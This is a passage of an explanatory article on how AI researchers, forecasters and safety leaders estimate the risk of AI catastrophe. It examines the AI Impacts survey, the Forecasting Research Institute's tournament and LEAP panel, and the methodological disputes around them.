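Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was one person's opinion, and he works on the problem he was warning about. The AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which also produced the forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, shows more broadly how AI researchers see the danger. Its risk questions covered more than extinction, and the median answer was 5%, though individual researchers disagreed widely. Headlines reduced these answers to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

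### How the survey worked

AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 2,778 of the 18,459 with working addresses responded (15%). They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, then offered it to everyone because the paid group responded at a much higher rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part.

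Each person saw a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes but left some questions with only a few hundred answers. About 95% of respondents answered one of three versions of the extinction question, and nearly all answered a separate question that gave extinction as an example. Critics have nonetheless taken the low counts to mean that most people skipped the extinction questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

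The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's forecasts of dates were gamma distributions, a flexible kind often used for waiting times. They averaged the curves year by year:

P(HLMI by year *t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] ÷ *n*

Here F₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The combined 50% date is not the average of everyone's 50% dates. If one person were certain HLMI would arrive in 2030 and another were certain of 2100, the combined curve would reach 50% in 2030. Respondents answered each risk question with a single probability, so no curve was needed.

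### The answers about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked everyone to assume that HLMI will eventually exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later it asked each person for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered any such outcome from AI, another covered only outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third covered only outcomes within the next 100 years.

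| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The third row is higher than the second, which is illogical. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering 10% or more passes half. A four-point difference in that share, from 47% to 51%, doubled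 the median.

The mean in the first row is surprisingly low. Assuming that HLMI exists should make a catastrophe more likely, yet the mean was 9%, compared with 16% for the question without that assumption. This may be partly because the first question also asked people to give probabilities for four other outcomes, while the second asked only about disaster. Some may also have counted disempowerment as merely "bad", or thought that less advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Any single figure for researchers' fear of AI therefore depends heavily on which question is used.

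The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in the earlier surveys of 2016 and 2022, but 2% in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same categories. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but they thought an extremely bad outcome was less likely. The mean probability they gave it fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two.

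### Why the mean is higher than the median

Suppose that nine researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe:

0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 80%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The mean is 143 ÷ 9, or about 16%. Seven of the nine answers are below the mean, because the two highest account for 110 of the 143 points. If the most worried researcher changed 80% to 40%, the mean would fall to about 11% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers are skewed the same way, because nobody can answer below 0% but a worried minority can give very high answers.

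The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who has to act on the answers and doesn't know which researchers to trust. If one adviser says 0% and another says 20%, and each seems equally likely to be right, the sensible estimate is 10%. However, people who answer carelessly or want to make a point can shift the mean a lot. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree, so the share who answered 10% or more is also worth reporting.

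### Optimists who see a serious risk

Most of the researchers expected advanced AI to turn out well. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and they made up

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%

of all respondents. Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, more than half of the people who saw that much danger were optimists. The pessimists were similarly open to the opposite result, and 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

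About 70% of the researchers wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. Only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases but also sees a 5% chance of disaster may well want more safety research without wanting to slow down.

When researchers were asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of fears about robots in films, or of predictions they considered exaggerated. They could still believe that there are also good reasons to worry.

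AI researchers were more concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, than about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

A team at University College London got a similar result by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because a researcher who worries most about deepfakes may also think there is a 10% chance of human extinction.

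### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) most often object to its 15% response rate. One reader commented that many AI researchers don't seem worried about the risks, and that those researchers may not have opened the survey.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people, and much better than the UCL team's 4%. This defends her methods but does not show that her sample is representative. Her stronger argument is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction.

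*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question before the event began. This audience was an extreme case of self-selection, and if the AI Impacts sample had consisted mostly of such people, its median could hardly have been as low as 5%.

Grace is less convincing about researchers who don't take part because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In all, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Grace points out that extinction first came up on the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. Even if all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share putting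 it at 5% or more would have fallen only from 58% to 49%.

The people who never opened the survey matter more, because there were so many of them. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would have given an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, the share among everyone AI Impacts reached is

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x*

If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents see a risk of at least 5%, the share of all researchers who do falls below half, and the median falls below 5%. That is quite possible, since 49% is only nine points lower than the share among respondents. For the overall share to fall below a quarter, however, fewer than 19% of non-respondents would have to see that much risk. The exact median is therefore sensitive to small differences between the two groups, but only a very large difference would make concern rare among AI researchers.

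AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that busy senior people would be less likely to reply, and authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely as average to take part. But seniority made little difference to the answers about risk, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia.

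Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might be more worried about discrimination and less worried about extinction, and the data can't show whether they are. The results therefore apply only to the kinds of researchers AI Impacts invited.

### Did the questions create the concern?

Dietterich declined because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In particular, some told people to assume that HLMI will exist. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

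The assumption that HLMI will exist doesn't explain the high risk answers, though. The three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their mean answers were all higher than the mean for the question that does. A respondent who thought HLMI impossible could have answered 0% to any of the three. Grace's *FAQ* doesn't address this objection directly, but it does address the broader complaint that the survey dwells on extinction. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction.

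Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. The general question did not specify a cause, but respondents gave higher estimates for the version that mentioned loss of control, so vagueness does not seem to have inflated the results.

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funders influenced the survey, because several of those funders also support campaigns about existential risk. Grace says she has no need to please anyone because money for this work has been easy to find. Her word alone doesn't settle the matter, but AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, and Adamczewski has released open-source code that anyone can use to repeat or change the analysis. Funders' views could still have affected which questions AI Impacts asked.

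### Do the percentages mean anything?

Small changes in wording shifted the researchers' forecasts by decades. The public's estimates of extinction risk changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events. Researchers who wrote "5%" might therefore have meant only "unlikely".

Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to use a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that many people gave 10% or more, which they can hardly have meant as a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, whereas one would expect them to give lower figures if the others were careless overestimates.

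The first two points make it unlikely that most of the answers stand for negligible probabilities, though they don't show that 5% is more accurate than 2%. The third is weaker because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its respondents the odds format with the same examples. If AI researchers' answers fell as sharply as the public's did, Grace's defence would be much weaker.

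Grace admits that the questions do not separate extinction from "severe disempowerment", which people could survive. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks they may have assigned little of the risk to literal extinction. The survey therefore supports a claim about existential catastrophe, but not the headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone.

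### Experts in AI are not experts in forecasting

Designing neural networks does not make a person better at predicting how governments, companies and machines will behave decades later. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and AI Impacts did not require them to justify their numbers.

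She replies that the guesses are still useful in two ways. They refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, which, if true, would have given the public a strong reason to relax. And governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to regulate a technology requires some view of its dangers. Both arguments are sound, but they justify investigating the risk more than relying on any particular percentage.

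The researchers' record of forecasting AI progress is another reason for caution. By 2022 and 2023, they expected 15 of 18 milestones to arrive later than they had forecast in 2016. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months.

AI progressed faster than the researchers forecast in 2023, most clearly in mathematics, where it took about three years to do what they had expected to take 27. Later experts also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

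Although the researchers underestimated progress, they may not have underestimated the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, so someone who put the risk at 5% in 2023 while expecting HLMI in the 2040s might put it higher today. But researchers now have far more capable systems to study, and some may have found them easier to control than they feared. Only a new survey could show which effect was larger.

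### What researchers have said since 2023

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they were not on the AI Impacts blog as of January 2026. Other surveys give some idea of how opinion has changed, though none uses the same questions.

For a report published in March 2025, an AAAI panel asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches to AI with more data and computing power would produce AGI. Some 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Those respondents could still expect somebody to find the missing method within a few years, although people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. Expecting new methods would also explain how about half of the researchers in the UCL survey could think AGI inevitable.

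For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

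In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that such automation could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was only 10%. The interviews can't show whether opinion has shifted since then, because Field and colleagues chose a small group of prominent people instead of sampling AI researchers as a whole.

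Researchers may also have become keener to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. The earlier question asked which pace would make people most optimistic and had no option to stop, so the difference in wording could explain some of the rise. But a change of opinion would not be surprising after a year in which AI solved problems that these researchers had not expected it to solve until about 2050.

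## What panels of forecasters say

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey had about a quarter of an hour for all its questions, and their payment did not depend on the quality of their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method. From June to October, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, argued about their forecasts and revised them. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two group sizes the wrong way round.)

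Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting contest run by an American intelligence agency. The contest's questions were mainly about near-term geopolitics, and predicting that is a rather different task from predicting human extinction.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later worked in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written arguments. The institute gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

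Paying people for accuracy is easy when a question will have an answer within a few years. For dates after 2030, the institute instead used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most closely scored highest. The hope is that predicting the conclusions of careful people requires working out what the evidence supports.

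A good reciprocal score, which comes from accurately predicting other people's forecasts, can also just reflect knowing those people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. This weakens the case for favoring the estimate from the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, who put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

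### The forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI alone:

| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
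| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The total risk from all causes was higher. Superforecasters put it at 9.05% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 1% for extinction. They thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074%). Dividing one median by the other gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to finish everyone off:

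AI: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 18%

nuclear weapons: 0.074 ÷ 4 ≈ 2%

The same calculation gives 25% for the AI experts. Participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

The smallest figures may be unreliable. The institute had found that the public gave much lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, but it did not ask the tournament's participants for odds. They were more used to probabilities than the public was, so the effect would probably have been smaller, but it could still have been large.

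Superforecasters thought AI deserved attention despite their low estimates. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the threats.

### Why the two sides did not converge

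The participants had four months to persuade each other, and they shared evidence and had money at stake. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

Part of the explanation is that experts and superforecasters met only in the later stages, and several participants recalled being tired by then. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who had spent years on the subject were unlikely to come across a decisive new argument in an online discussion.

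In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. The assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered this survey.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times afterwards, which suggests that the two groups did not disagree mainly about whether AGI was coming.

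Later work found a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, ran a small pilot with the institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to suppose that AI was outdoing human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups almost agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But on extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of world energy use in a single year, every expert median was above 18% and every superforecaster median was below 0.5%. That gap remained when they were told to suppose that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

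*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, and had them look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups had thought hard about the question, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 170, so an average would represent neither group's view.

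### How accurate they were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
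|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they too thought the olympiad result very unlikely. The same general improvement in language models led to all four results, so the forecasting failures were hardly independent.

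Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect fast change in their own field.

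Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two crude formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so these results do not settle who is right about 2100.

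The surprise about AI does suggest that the superforecasters' overall estimate was too low, because it rested partly on doubt that AGI would come at all. In the survey after the tournament, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. But even if they had become certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their median for extinction would have been 1%, half the AI experts' estimate that didn't assume AGI. A forecaster who thinks AGI would be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2065 would give a higher estimate. To reach the experts' 6%, though, superforecasters would have to change their minds about what AGI would do, and AI winning an olympiad medal is weak evidence about that.

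Another batch of questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's participants submitted their final forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. To follow opinion as AI changes, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, with monthly surveys for at least three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

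LEAP launched with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) wanted the experts a government would be most likely to consult, so they approached highly cited researchers, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and researchers at think tanks. Invited experts could recommend others.

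The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants explain their answers in writing, and part of their pay depends on accuracy. Most questions specify exactly what would count as the event happening. These are improvements on a one-off survey, but paying for accuracy can do little to improve a forecast about 2100.

Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's main recruitment lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey, less than half AI Impacts' response rate. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to make the sample resemble those lists in traits they can observe, and this leaves their main results unchanged. As in opinion polls, weighting can't correct for traits they don't observe, such as a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

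LEAP's experts, like the tournament's forecasters, seem to underestimate AI progress. In 2025 the median expert thought AI would score 75% on the first three tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on a harder tier. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. AI reached that milestone little more than a year after the forecasts.

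The panel had begun to expect more of AI even before these results. LEAP asks how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the groups halved, so nine months of AI progress may have brought them closer together than four months of argument did in 2022. In the spring survey, their median dates for AGI were only three years apart. However, the ten-point scale measures AI's importance, and the two groups had differed most about its danger.

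### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. Experts estimated the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

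| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid column is close to an estimate of the danger from AGI, but its machine rivals the best people and can also do physical work, which is more than AGI has to do. The scenarios also describe progress only up to 2030, so the rapid column covers only a machine that exists by then, and AGI that arrives in 2045 could fall under "slow".

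In the rapid-progress scenario, the median risk estimate rises by about two percentage points a decade between 2030 and 2050, and by one point a decade after that. Experts seem to think the early decades would be the most dangerous. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

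The median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe, higher than LEAP's 10%, even though they had not assumed rapid progress. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, so the groups aren't strictly comparable, but the tournament seems to have attracted unusually worried experts.

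LEAP's definition of catastrophe differs from existential catastrophe: it would include an engineered plague from which humanity recovered, but exclude a permanent loss of control to machines in which nobody died. If LEAP's experts thought that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, as the tournament's experts seem to have thought, their 10% estimate for catastrophe would imply an extinction risk of about 2.5%. The risk of permanent disempowerment would be additional.

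Forecasts depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. MIT counted a result as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, so superforecasters are willing to predict serious harm from AI.

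The Forecasting Research Institute also reports experts' forecasts about crime and politics. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. The median expert expected reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. They gave even odds that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

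### Turning two estimates into one

Neither column gives the overall risk, which also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose for simplicity that progress must be either slow or rapid, and let *w* be the chance that it is rapid. The overall risk by 2100 is then

*w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 2%

| Invented chance of rapid progress | Overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
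| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

Each additional ten percentage points of probability assigned to rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimated risk. Two people who accept both of LEAP's figures can therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of three.

The formula is exact for one person's probabilities, but it can go wrong with medians, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Take three imaginary experts who all put the risk at 2% if progress is slow:

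| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 32.4% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 3.6% |
| C | 50% | 4% | 3% |

The median chance of rapid progress is C's 50%, and the median risk if it happens is B's 10%. Putting these into the formula gives 6%, but the median of the three overall risks is 3.6%. To avoid this error, one has to calculate each person's overall risk before taking the median, as the institute did with AI's share of total risk.

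### How likely is rapid progress?

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the survey had not asked for that probability, so the 23% is not the real value for *w* that it seemed to be.

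The difference matters, as explained by titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expert's best forecast of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

which is well above the expert's own probability of 23%. titotal suspects that many panellists misread the long question and gave a probability after all, as one superforecaster admitted doing. If so, the average mixes answers to different questions and nobody can now separate them.

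The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question because it can check a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a fair reason to ask about the vote, but the institute could also have asked for the probability of "rapid" progress. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and titotal does not think it undermines the rest of the report.

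Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the "slow" scenario was already very advanced. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Presenting this as the least that might happen could push people towards faster forecasts. The survey asked only for the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", but the framing could still have influenced their thinking. The programming part looks much less ambitious now than it did in 2025, but the robots are still a demanding requirement. The 2% catastrophe forecast for slow progress may therefore be based on considerably better AI than the word "slow" suggests.

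The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, gives a cleaner estimate of *w* because it asked economists for probabilities directly. On average, they gave the rapid scenario 14%, and moderate or rapid progress together 61%, which leaves 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. LEAP's published summary has no catastrophe figure for moderate progress, but the figure is presumably between 2% and 10%, which would put the overall risk by 2100 between about 3% and 7%. This range is rough because it combines medians with averages from a different group of people. The economists also answered before AI's mathematical successes of autumn 2026, and they might well give rapid progress more than 14% today.

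## How the answer depends on who is asked

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the danger than most other experts. The 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 were attendees of a summit on existential security, and their median date for AGI was 2033. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for much the same outcome.

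The summit's question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. One respondent was thinking mainly of wars and social collapse brought on by new technology. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not call it disempowerment if AI ran the world but human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

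Even in this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates statistically account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

### Why people in AI safety are more worried

People often join the AI safety field because they are already worried, and this alone could produce a high median risk estimate. Suppose that among 1,000 AI researchers, 700 put the risk at 2%, 250 at 10% and 50 at 50%, so their median is 2%. If 1% of the first group, 4% of the second and 40% of the third go to work on AI safety, those 37 people (7 + 10 + 20) have a median of 50%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

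A sceptic might study the arguments, become convinced and change career as a result. That person's high estimate would deserve more weight than one held from the start, but researchers can't distinguish the two from a survey taken afterwards.

One critic of the summit survey complained about a further kind of selection. The critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, then recommended memos by prominent people who held those ideas, and then polled the guests. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk, and that the memos probably had little influence, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading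 any. This is a reasonable answer about the memos, which were mostly about how to divide money and effort, but it doesn't address the invitations, which matter more for the 25%.

### Estimates by well-known individuals

Well-known people in AI have given figures that range from almost zero to almost certain. Few of them are estimates of the same thing.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
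| Paul Christiano, 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if somebody builds superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction in the next few decades |
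| Elon Musk | About 10–20% | AI ends humanity, with no date given |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on which outcome counts as doom. In the same 2023 post, he put human extinction at only about 20%, so a journalist could truthfully report either number as his P(doom).

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several figures too. In 2024 he said he personally put the risk above 50%, but lowered his estimate to 10–20% after considering other people's views. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he called 10% a reasonable estimate but said nobody really knew how to make one, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). His estimate of the timing had changed more. He once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come within ten.

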